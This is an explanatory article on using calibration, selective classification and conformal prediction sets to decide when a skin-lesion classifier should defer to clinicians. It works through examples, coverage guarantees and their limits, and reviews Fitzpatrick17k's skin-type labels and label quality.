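# Deferring uncertain skin lesion diagnoses to clinicians with conformal prediction

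## What a skin-image classifier reports, and why it should sometimes abstain

A skin-image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture of a patch of skin and assigns a probability to each diagnosis on a fixed list. The current generation, built on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), is about a decade old, and much of the work has focused on skin cancer. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, recount how Esteva and colleagues trained a network on roughly 130,000 clinical images in 2017 and reported performance on a level with dermatologists. Even a classifier that performs well on average gets some lesions wrong. One response is deferral, in which the program answers the cases where its output looks trustworthy and passes the rest to a clinician.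 Conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the single diagnosis with a list of possible ones, can help decide which cases to pass on.

### One lesion, from photograph to answer

Suppose a patient has a new spot on the cheek and a doctor photographs it. The network puts the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, and its last layer produces one raw number, a logit, for each diagnosis on its list. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Developers read these numbers as probabilities. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which basal cell carcinoma gets 0.51, squamous cell carcinoma 0.27 and seborrheic keratosis 0.13, with the remaining 0.09 spread over the rest of the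 list. The program reports the diagnosis with the highest number, basal cell carcinoma.

Seborrheic keratosis is a benign, or harmless, growth. Both carcinomas are malignant, meaning their cells can invade surrounding tissue. The two carcinomas have a combined probability of 0.78, and a doctor deciding whether to remove the spot may care more about that sum than about which carcinoma is more likely.

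The type of image also matters. Doctors take dermoscopic images through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier held against the skin that reduces glare and shows structures just below the surface. Clinical photographs come from ordinary cameras or phones and vary much more in lighting, distance and focus. Most of the later evidence rests on Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of clinical photographs.

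Checking a classifier's answer requires an independent diagnosis. For suspected cancer, the reference standard is biopsy, in which a doctor removes some or all of the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Many images in public collections were never checked by biopsy, and their labels are an expert's opinion of the photograph. Such opinions differ a good deal. Dolphin and Knowles studied 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves, each with lists of possible diagnoses from three dermatologists. A dermatologist's first choice appeared anywhere on either colleague's list only 58% of the time. These cases were harder than average because the selection procedure tended to keep those on which the panel disagreed. Even so, when labels are expert opinions, some of a classifier's apparent errors are only disagreements with the expert.

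### When a high probability is wrong

The 0.51 for the spot on the cheek looks like the chance that the answer is right, so about half of such answers should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy in this way at every level. For example, of 100 predictions that each carry a probability of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence (the top probability), taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins.

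Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs of everyday things in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. A five-layer network of an older design had an error of 4.9%, although it classified images less accurately. They attribute the poor calibration to training, which rewards a network for putting probability on the recorded label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. The inflated probabilities carry over to new images, where the network is right less often.

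Their preferred repair, temperature scaling, needs a single number. Using labelled images kept out of training, the developer chooses a temperature *T* and divides every logit *z* by it before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With *T* = 2, and with the leftover 0.09 counted as one entry, the example's probabilities of 0.51, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.09 become 0.38, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.16. Basal cell carcinoma still comes first, because dividing all the logits by the same number cannot change which one is largest. The classifier therefore gives the same answers, including the same mistakes, with lower confidence. On the 110-layer network, calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. In *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026), a temperature of about 2.5 also reduced a skin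 classifier's calibration error, to 0.9%.

Temperature scaling does little to help decide which cases to trust. That depends on the order in which confidence ranks the cases, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* When only two answers are possible, such as benign and malignant, temperature scaling leaves the order unchanged. With more than two, some cases can swap places. For example, one image might split 0.60 to 0.40 between two diagnoses, while another gives 0.65 to one diagnosis and spreads the rest evenly over nine others. At *T* = 2 their top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.31, so the first image now ranks higher. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, such swaps hardly helped. Temperature scaling improved calibration for every network they tried, but the separation of right answers from wrong ones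 stayed about the same. Averaging several separately trained networks improved that separation most.

Calibration also depends on the images the developer used for it. Networks grow more overconfident as new images move away from the training data, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that temperature scaling does not stop calibration error from rising. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, found the same problem in skin-image classifiers. They trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles, and calibrated them on held-out images. On images from a Veterans Affairs teledermatology service, one model should have been right 90.7% of the time according to its calibration, but it was right 77.2% of the time.

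Young and colleagues then gave that model images of two kinds of keratosis that were not in its training set. It classified some of them as melanoma with about the same confidence as it did real melanomas. This can happen because softmax divides a total of 1 among the listed diagnoses and assigns nothing to any other disease.

A classifier can rank lesions well and still report inaccurate probabilities. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited the program that won a large melanoma competition in 2020. On the competition's dermoscopic images, its AUROC, the chance that a random melanoma scores higher than a random benign lesion, was 0.949 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet it tended to overestimate risk on those images. At a threshold that caught 95% of the 261 melanomas, it also flagged 3,157 benign lesions. On 603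 new images from a New York cancer hospital, its AUROC was 0.850.

Asking a general-purpose AI model how sure it is does not solve the problem, at least for the models that Dolphin and Knowles tried. They gave 318 patient-photographed cases to three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) and asked for diagnoses with a confidence rating from one to five. Diagnoses with the top rating matched at least one of three dermatologists between 47% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. More seriously for deferral, the rating of the first-choice diagnosis barely varied. It averaged just over 4 and had a correlation of at most 0.18 with the dermatologists' confidence. Stronger models, which the study left out because of cost, may do better.

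### Answering some cases and deferring the rest

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow gave the optimum rule for when a classifier should abstain. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of *c*. If the top diagnosis has probability *p*, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, which is also the expected penalty for answering. The program should therefore answer when *p* is above 1 − *c* and abstain when it is below. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates the rule with *c* = 0.2, so the program answers only when *p* is above 0.8. The top diagnosis for the spot on the cheek has probability 0.51, so answering has an expected penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.2 for abstaining, and the case goes to a clinician.

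Chow's result assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, tested on remote-sensing images. The simple version above also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is hard to defend when a mistake can be either a missed melanoma or an unnecessary biopsy.

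*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection is for an image that fits several diagnoses, like the cheek lesion with its two competing carcinomas. Novelty rejection is for an image unlike anything in the training set, like the keratoses in Young and colleagues' experiment. A threshold on the top probability can be used for ambiguity rejection, but that experiment is a good reason not to rely on it for novelty rejection.

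Researchers now usually call this kind of system a selective classifier. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) judge such a system by its answer rate, the share of cases it answers itself, and its selective error, the error rate among those answers.

Ten invented lesions show how the two change with the threshold. Their top probabilities are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.51, and the last is the spot on the cheek. Suppose biopsy shows that the answers at 0.88, 0.64 and 0.55 are wrong and the other seven are right. The system answers whenever the top probability reaches the threshold.

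| Threshold | Answered | Wrong among them | Answer rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

Raising the threshold lowers both numbers and sends more lesions to the clinicians. At 0.90 they see seven lesions, four of which the program had classified correctly. The program still gives the wrong answer it scored at 0.88 at every threshold in the table except the last. A perfect ordering by confidence would have put all three mistakes at the bottom, so the program could have answered the other seven cases without error. Its actual accuracy when it answers seven cases is 86%, and Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this and 100% the selective classification gap.

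The selective error is not guaranteed to fall at every step either. At a threshold of 0.85, four answers remain and one is wrong, so the error rises back to 25%. Young and colleagues saw the same effect on 100 dermoscopic images. The model's seven most confident answers were right and the eighth was wrong, so including the eighth lowered accuracy from 100% to 87.5%.

With larger labelled sets, the method works reasonably well. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to choose a threshold for a classifier of everyday objects, aiming for an error of at most 1% with 99.9% probability. On new images, the system answered 78.6% of cases with an error of 0.92%. For skin, *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports an accuracy of 89.7% without deferral, 93.2% after deferring the most uncertain 10% of cases,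 and 95.1% after deferring 20%. At these rates, deferring the first 100 of 1,000 lesions removes about 42 errors, and deferring the next 100 removes about 22. Roughly 39 errors remain among the 800 answers, some made with high confidence.

The network can instead learn when to abstain during training. Young and colleagues tried one such method on melanoma and found no advantage over ordinary training.

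### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has two meanings in these papers. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, uses it for the answer rate when it says that a higher threshold "usually lowers coverage and aims to lower risk". Geifman and El-Yaniv use it the same way, as do Rabanser and Papernot. Lu and colleagues use it for the probability that the true diagnosis is on the list a conformal method returns. The two measures can differ widely. A system that returns a long list for every image might include the true diagnosis 95% of the time and never commit to a single answer. Its coverage would be 95% in the conformal sense and zero as an answer rate.

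From here on, "coverage" means only conformal coverage, the share of cases whose prediction set (the list of possible diagnoses) includes the recorded diagnosis. The definition uses the recorded diagnosis because coverage can be checked only against labels. The "answer rate" is the share of cases that the system answers itself.

### Skin type, and what an average can hide

Researchers often sort patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I to VI, to check whether a classifier works equally well for everyone. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI, the darkest, hardly ever burns. Machine-learning researchers now use it as a colour scale. Lu and colleagues, for example, describe it as a six-point scale that estimates the amount of melanin in the skin. The colour in a photograph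 depends partly on the lighting, and it is little guide to how the skin burns.

Some researchers criticize the use of Fitzpatrick skin type as a substitute for skin tone. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) cites a paper by Ware and colleagues on the Fitzpatrick scale's racial limitations and another in which Okoji, Taylor and Lipoff argue for replacing it. It also cites the 2023 Monk scale, which grades skin tone directly. Fitzpatrick17k has Fitzpatrick labels, so most of the evidence has to use type in place of tone.

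Developers train dermatology models mostly on image collections that focus on light skin and cancer, according to *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026). Test sets can be just as unbalanced. The 603 hospital images in Dominique and colleagues' audit include 22 lesions on type IV skin and none on types V or VI. The program's AUROC in that set was highest for type IV, at 0.947, but only three of those 22 lesions were melanomas.

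The test data in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) includes 1,585 images from one skin-tone group and 4 from another, so a classifier could get all four wrong and lose at most 0.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Errors on a rare cancer can also have little effect on average accuracy, although missing a cancer may harm the patient far more than most other errors.

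## Turning a classifier's scores into prediction sets

Conformal prediction adds one step after a classifier is trained, without changing the classifier. The developer measures the classifier's errors on labelled images it did not train on, and uses the result to set how long its lists of diagnoses must be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, trace the idea to work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 1999. The version in general use, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and is named for splitting the labelled images once, into a training part and a calibration part.

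### Fixing the threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that works with any classifier:

1. Hold out *n* labelled images that play no part in training. These are the calibration images.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a diagnosis fits an image according to the classifier. The simplest is 1 minus the probability of that diagnosis. Compute it for the recorded diagnosis of each calibration image.
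3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the miscoverage level, the share of cases in which the set may miss the recorded diagnosis.
4. For a new image, score every diagnosis on the list. The prediction set consists of all those that score at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration images and α = 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.24, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.46, 0.52, 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.80 and 0.93. The threshold is 0.80, so a diagnosis enters the set if its probability is at least 0.20.

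The calibration images must be ones the network wasn't trained on, because its inflated probabilities on training images would make the scores too small and the lists too short. At α = 10%, at least nine calibration images are needed. With only eight, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and every list contains every diagnosis. At α = 1%, the minimum is 99 images.

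### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. With 19 calibration images, there are 20 scores, counting the score of the new image's recorded diagnosis. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/20. The prediction set contains the recorded diagnosis exactly when the new score is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score. That happens when the new score is among the 18 smallest of the 20, which has probability 18/20, or 90%.

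The same argument for any *n* gives a probability of ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(*n* + 1), so

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{recorded diagnosis in the set}) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 500 calibration images and α = 10%, coverage is between 90% and 90.2%. Ties between scores can push coverage above 90.2% but never below 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is a book on the theory.

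The proof does not require an accurate classifier. If the scores were random numbers, the sets would still reach 90% coverage, but on a list of 100 diagnoses each set would contain about 90 of them. A good classifier reaches the same coverage with much smaller sets. Calibration can also correct coverage when the classifier's probabilities are badly off. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on screening for retinal disease, sets built directly from the raw probabilities contained the recorded diagnosis between 0% and 37% of the time. Conformal calibration brought coverage close to the target even for a network near the bottom of that range.

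Calibrating prediction sets this way requires labelled images that the developer keeps out of training. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) describes an alternative for small collections. The method divides the images into parts, trains one classifier for each part on all the other images, and scores every image with the classifier that did not train on it. The proven minimum coverage drops to slightly under 1 − 2α, or just under 80% for a 90% target, although coverage in the paper's experiments was typically 90% or higher. Training many networks also takes more computation than training one.

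### Three lesions and an empty set

Suppose the classifier chooses among ten diagnoses and the threshold is 0.80, as above. The first lesion is an ordinary mole, and the classifier gives "mole" a probability of 0.95. The score for "mole" is therefore 0.05, and every other diagnosis scores at least 0.95, so the prediction set contains only "mole". A set with one diagnosis is called a singleton.

For the second lesion, the spot on the cheek, the classifier gives the two carcinomas probabilities of 0.51 and 0.27, and seborrheic keratosis 0.13. Their scores are 0.49, 0.73 and 0.87, so the set contains both carcinomas and leaves out the keratosis, which is benign. Lu and colleagues show a set with all three diagnoses, which would require a threshold of at least 0.87 with the simple score.

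The third is a blurred photograph of a rash. The classifier's probabilities are 0.16, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. None reaches 0.20, so the set is empty.

An empty set means that no diagnosis fits the image as well as the recorded diagnoses fitted most of the calibration images, not that the patient has no disease. That poor fit is a sensible reason to ask a clinician. Every empty set also counts as a miss, so if 5% of all sets are empty and coverage is 90%, about 5% of the non-empty sets miss the correct diagnosis.

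Better classifiers can produce more empty sets. If the 18th smallest calibration score had been 0.30 because the classifier was usually right and confident, any image with a top probability below 0.70 would get an empty set. Some programs avoid this by always including the top diagnosis. This cannot lower coverage, but the rash would then get a set with one diagnosis at a probability of 0.16, which would look as certain as the mole's. Empty sets also don't reliably identify diseases missing from the classifier's list. Young and colleagues' network gave some unfamiliar keratoses high melanoma probabilities, and such an image could get a set containing only melanoma.

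### Adding up the probabilities

Romano and colleagues object to the simple score because it applies one probability threshold to easy and hard images alike. When a classifier is nearly sure, the recorded diagnosis passes easily. When ten diagnoses are about equally likely, even the correct one may fail. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), ranks the diagnoses by probability and scores each one by the running total down to and including it:

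$$s(x,y)=p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}+\dots+p_{(k)}$$

Here *y* is the diagnosis in place *k*. For the spot on the cheek, basal cell carcinoma scores 0.51, squamous cell carcinoma 0.78 and seborrheic keratosis 0.91. The developer computes this score for the recorded diagnosis of each calibration image and again takes the 18th smallest of the 19 scores as the threshold. Because the score includes the full probability of the recorded diagnosis, the threshold can be above 0.90 even when the probabilities are exactly right. Overconfidence also tends to raise the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which 90% coverage requires a threshold of 0.93.

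With a threshold of 0.90, Angelopoulos and Bates's version adds diagnoses in order until the running total reaches 0.90, and includes the diagnosis that brings it there. The mole's list still has one diagnosis, because its first score, 0.95, already exceeds 0.90. The cheek lesion gets all three diagnoses. For the rash, the totals are 0.16, 0.30, 0.43, 0.55, 0.66, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.91, so the list contains eight of the ten diagnoses.

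Keeping that last diagnosis means that APS never returns an empty set, but it makes the lists somewhat longer. Romano and colleagues' original version counts only a random fraction of the last diagnosis's probability, which brings coverage closer to the target but can produce empty sets. At the same threshold, the mole would get an empty set about 5% of the time, whenever the random fraction of 0.95 exceeded 0.90. With the simple score, an empty set suggests a puzzling image, but this one would be for a lesion about which the classifier is nearly certain. The same photograph could also get a different list if someone submitted it twice. A clinician would find both behaviors hard to interpret, so the version without randomness seems the better choice in a clinic.

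APS tends to return long lists when there are many possible diagnoses. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to noise among the unlikely ones, whose order is mostly chance. If the recorded diagnosis of some calibration images lands far down that order, the threshold rises and every list grows. Their remedy, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty λ for each place beyond the first *k*<sub>reg</sub>:

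$$s(x,y)=p_{(1)}+\dots+p_{(k)}+\lambda\,\max(0,\;k-k_{\mathrm{reg}})$$

With *k*<sub>reg</sub> = 2 and λ = 0.1, the third diagnosis for the rash scores 0.43 + 0.10 = 0.53, the fourth 0.75 and the fifth 0.96. The calibration scores rise as well. If the new threshold is 0.92, the list stops at five diagnoses.

| Lesion | 1 minus probability, threshold 0.80 | APS, threshold 0.90 | RAPS, threshold 0.92 |
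|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 1 diagnosis | 1 | 1 |
| Spot on the cheek | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Blurred rash | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The penalty can make sets much smaller when there are many categories. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two methods at 90% coverage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories, using one of their most accurate networks. APS sets averaged 19.7 categories and RAPS sets 2.0. However, a strong penalty can make coverage uneven. With λ = 1 and a different network, no set had more than five categories, and sets of four or five contained the right answer only 83% of the time, compared with 93% for sets of at most one. Overall coverage was still 90% because easy images made up for the hard ones. Light penalties, with λ between 0.001 and 0.01, gave more even coverage than either APS or a heavy penalty.

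Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score gives the smallest sets on average. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, found the same on CIFAR-100 at 99% coverage, where the simple score's sets averaged 10.6 categories, compared with 14 to 19 for three alternatives, including APS and RAPS. Its sets are smaller partly because they tend to leave out the correct category too often on hard images. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same bias towards easy cases and reports that APS usually spreads coverage more evenly. Researchers still use the simple score on skin images, for example in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026).

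The choice of score determines what a clinician sees in a hard case. For the rash, the simple score returns an empty set, and APS returns a list too long to guide treatment, though its length is a clear warning. RAPS returns something closer to a differential diagnosis, the list of candidates a doctor would draw up, but when its penalty is strong, it is most likely to miss the right diagnosis in hard cases. Programs for skin conditions often show a fixed number of top diagnoses, according to Stutz and colleagues. A conformal list has the advantage that its length changes with the image.

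### How far one threshold can land from its target

The 90% coverage in the proof is an average over the random choice of both the calibration images and the next patient. A clinic draws its calibration images once and uses the same threshold for every patient. If those images happen to be easy to classify, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90% for as long as the clinic uses it.

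The size of this effect has an exact formula. Replace each calibration score by the share of all future scores that lie below it. These *n* shares are then random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the system is the one in the threshold's position. Such a number follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Angelopoulos and Bates give it as

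$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With α = 10%, 500 images give Beta(451, 50) and 100 images give Beta(91, 10). The last column below shows where coverage falls for the middle 95% of possible calibration sets.

| Calibration images | Standard deviation of coverage | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 74% to 99% |
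| 100 | 3.0 points | 84% to 95% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87% to 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

The coverage guarantee holds with 19 calibration images, but a clinic needs far more, because about one such set in 12 would leave true coverage under 80%. Halving the spread in coverage between calibration sets takes roughly four times as many images, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 for most purposes.

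Even with 500 images, nearly half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, mostly by a point or two. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of reaching 90% can aim for 92% by setting α = 8%. With 500 images, this lowers the chance of ending up below 90% to about 6%, but it makes the lists longer.

Measuring coverage also adds noise. If the developer calibrates on 500 images and tests on another 500, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. A result of 88% is therefore no evidence of a fault, but 80% would be a good reason to look for a programming error or a difference between the two sets of images.

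### An early comparison on skin lesions

Several other methods estimate the uncertainty of a classifier's answer. *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification* (Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran, 2023) compared conformal prediction with two of them. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but its design shows why such comparisons are difficult.

Fayyad and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on HAM10000, a public collection of more than 10,000 dermoscopic images with seven diagnoses. For conformal prediction, they used APS with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target. For Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in the network while it classifies an image, they ran each image 1,000 times and used the variance of the answers as the uncertainty. For evidential deep learning, they retrained the network with a different objective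 so that it outputs an amount of evidence for each diagnosis, and little total evidence means high uncertainty. They then compared each method's average uncertainty for correctly and wrongly classified images, using 1,103 test images.

| Method | Accuracy | Average uncertainty when right | Average uncertainty when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.8% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Evidential learning | 85.7% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
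| Conformal prediction (APS) | 86.7% | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The table does not support Fayyad and colleagues' conclusion that conformal prediction was the best of the three methods, because the methods' uncertainty scales measure different things. The conformal values match the average prediction set size divided by seven, and the dropout values are variances. Wrong answers had nine times the uncertainty of right ones under dropout, but only twice under conformal prediction. Dividing the gap between the two averages by the typical spread within the groups shows that dropout separates wrong answers from right ones most clearly, at about 2.3 standard deviations against 1.6 for each of the other methods. A fairer test would let each method defer the same share of cases and compare the remaining errors. The slightly higher accuracy of conformal prediction is that of the unmodified network.

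They also tested the network on Dermofit, a collection of skin images taken with different equipment. They write that conformal prediction gave the highest uncertainty there, as it should on unfamiliar images, but in their published table it has the lowest, 0.08 against 0.86 for dropout. The experiment supports neither conclusion until this contradiction is resolved.

APS lists averaged 2.84 diagnoses when the network was right and 5.54 when it was wrong. A list of five or six rules out only one or two of the seven possible diagnoses. RAPS cut the averages to 1.19 and 2.35. The study's overall averages, 4.19 for APS and 1.77 for RAPS, weight right and wrong answers equally, although the network was right 86.7% of the time. Weighting by accuracy gives about 3.2 and 1.3. Fayyad and colleagues also observed that the shorter lists make some wrong answers look more certain.

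Later work is less concerned with which method is best. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, used plain single networks on HAM10000 because earlier benchmarks had found them about as good at estimating uncertainty as dropout or groups of networks. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) covers several methods and tasks on a more varied collection of skin lesions and, as its title suggests, finds a common pattern across them. *Beyond Accuracy* applies conformal calibration on top of the other methods. This seems more sensible than choosing between them, because dropout can supply the scores and calibration then adds a coverage guarantee that dropout lacks.

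More recent skin studies often compare conformal methods with one another. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), for instance, calibrates on HAM10000 and tests APS and several newer variants on two external datasets.

### Where the guarantee stops

The 90% coverage guarantee applies to the procedure over many patients. It does not mean that the patient with the spot on the cheek has a 90% chance of having one of the two carcinomas. Among patients with an empty set, coverage is zero, and higher coverage among other patients makes up the difference. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), a study of skin lesions, describes the method as giving an uncertainty bound for each individual. Each patient does get a prediction set, and its size is a useful hint of how difficult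 the case is, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to each set individually.

No score can close this gap completely. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) explain that exact coverage for every possible image is out of reach without assumptions about the data. If there were only a few possible images, a developer could collect many labelled cases of each and set a separate threshold for each one. This isn't possible for photographs of skin, which practically never repeat. Kaur and colleagues also found that, among misclassified images in large collections, coverage dropped as the classifier's confidence rose, even after temperature scaling. This is a problem for deferral because confident errors look the safest.

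The same limit applies to individual diseases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, one group makes up 90% of people and another 10%. If the sets always include the right answer for the first group and never for the second, overall coverage is exactly 90%. In a skin clinic, the first group could be harmless lesions and the second melanomas. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on HAM10000. They calibrated APS on 500 images and met the overall target, but coverage was above the target for moles, the most common diagnosis, and below it for melanoma and every other diagnosis.

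Average coverage can also hide low coverage for some skin types. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a clinic in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black, with coverage of 92% and 62%, respectively. Average coverage is 90.5%, which meets a 90% target. Separate thresholds for each group or diagnosis can fix this, but each threshold needs its own calibration images, and the spread of the Beta distribution for coverage then depends only on the number of images used for that threshold. With 100 images for a skin type, the standard deviation is again 3 points.

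The coverage guarantee is also only for the recorded diagnosis. If that diagnosis is an opinion based on a photograph, the guarantee doesn't extend to what a biopsy would show.

The proof fails if new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, for example because of a new camera or a different mix of patients. It does not require the calibration images to come from the same distribution as the training images, although Fayyad and colleagues write that they must. A network trained on one hospital's images keeps its guarantee at a second hospital if it is calibrated on images from the second, though its lists may be longer there.

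## Choosing calibration images: what Fitzpatrick17k contains

A fault in the calibration images affects every prediction set the system returns. Researchers who want clinical photographs with skin-type labels often use Fitzpatrick17k, which is large and free. It was built to study how accuracy varies with skin type, and two later audits found faults in it that matter a good deal for calibration.

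### Two atlases and 114 captions

Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, took 16,577 photographs from two online dermatology atlases, 12,672 from DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico. Each photograph keeps its atlas diagnosis. They left out 22 categories that were too broad, too rare or poorly photographed, and kept 114 conditions with between 53 and 653 images each. They also sorted the images into three groups: 2,234 show benign growths, 2,263 show malignant growths, and 12,080 show conditions that are not growths, mostly inflammatory ones. A single threshold calibrated on all the images therefore mostly reflects how well the classifier handles these non-growth conditions, which may not suit a clinic that wants help with suspicious spots.

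The atlas labels are not known to have been confirmed by biopsy. A dermatologist checked a random sample of 504 images and judged that 69.0% clearly showed the labelled condition. Another 19.2% might have shown it but needed further tests, 6.3% only resembled it, 3.4% had the wrong label and 2.0% fitted none of these categories. A second dermatologist confirmed the error rate.

Annotators at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, then assigned a Fitzpatrick skin type to each photograph. Between two and five people labelled each image, depending on how well they agreed and how accurate they had been before. They could not determine the type in 565 images. Multiplying out the published percentages gives approximate counts for the rest:

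| Skin type | Images | Malignant | Malignant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2,950 | 460 | 15% |
| II | 4,810 | 740 | 15% |
| III | 3,310 | 460 | 14% |
| IV | 2,780 | 300 | 11% |
| V | 1,530 | 150 | 10% |
| VI | 640 | 60 | 10% |

A random tenth of the collection would include about 64 images of type VI skin, the darkest, and about six of those would be malignant. Setting a separate threshold for malignant type VI images at 90% coverage takes at least nine. Of the 114 conditions, 25 have no type VI image. The share of malignant images for each skin type reflects what the atlases published, not how often patients with that skin type get cancer. Because the mix of conditions differs by skin type, a difference in coverage between two types may come partly from the conditions photographed on them.

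Groh and colleagues trained a standard image network on a random 80% of the collection and tested it on the rest. The network's top prediction matched the recorded diagnosis for 20.2% of images, compared with 0.9% for random guessing, and its top three included the recorded diagnosis for 35.4%. A classifier this weak needs long lists of possible diagnoses to reach 90% coverage.

In a second experiment, they trained the network on two neighbouring skin types and tested it on the other four. The table gives the accuracy on each type.

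| Trained on | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| III and IV | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| V and VI | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |

Accuracy was highest on the types closest to the training images, which Groh and colleagues connect to skin conditions looking different on different skin. The rows are hard to compare because the first network had 7,755 training images and the last only 2,168. The mix of conditions matters too. When they trained on a random sample of all types, accuracy was 28.9% on type V and 15.8% on type I, although the collection has about twice as many type I images. Still, the pattern within each row matters for calibration. If a classifier does worse on dark skin, its nonconformity scores are higher there, and a threshold set mostly on light skin will be too low for patients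 with dark skin.

### How far to trust a skin-type label

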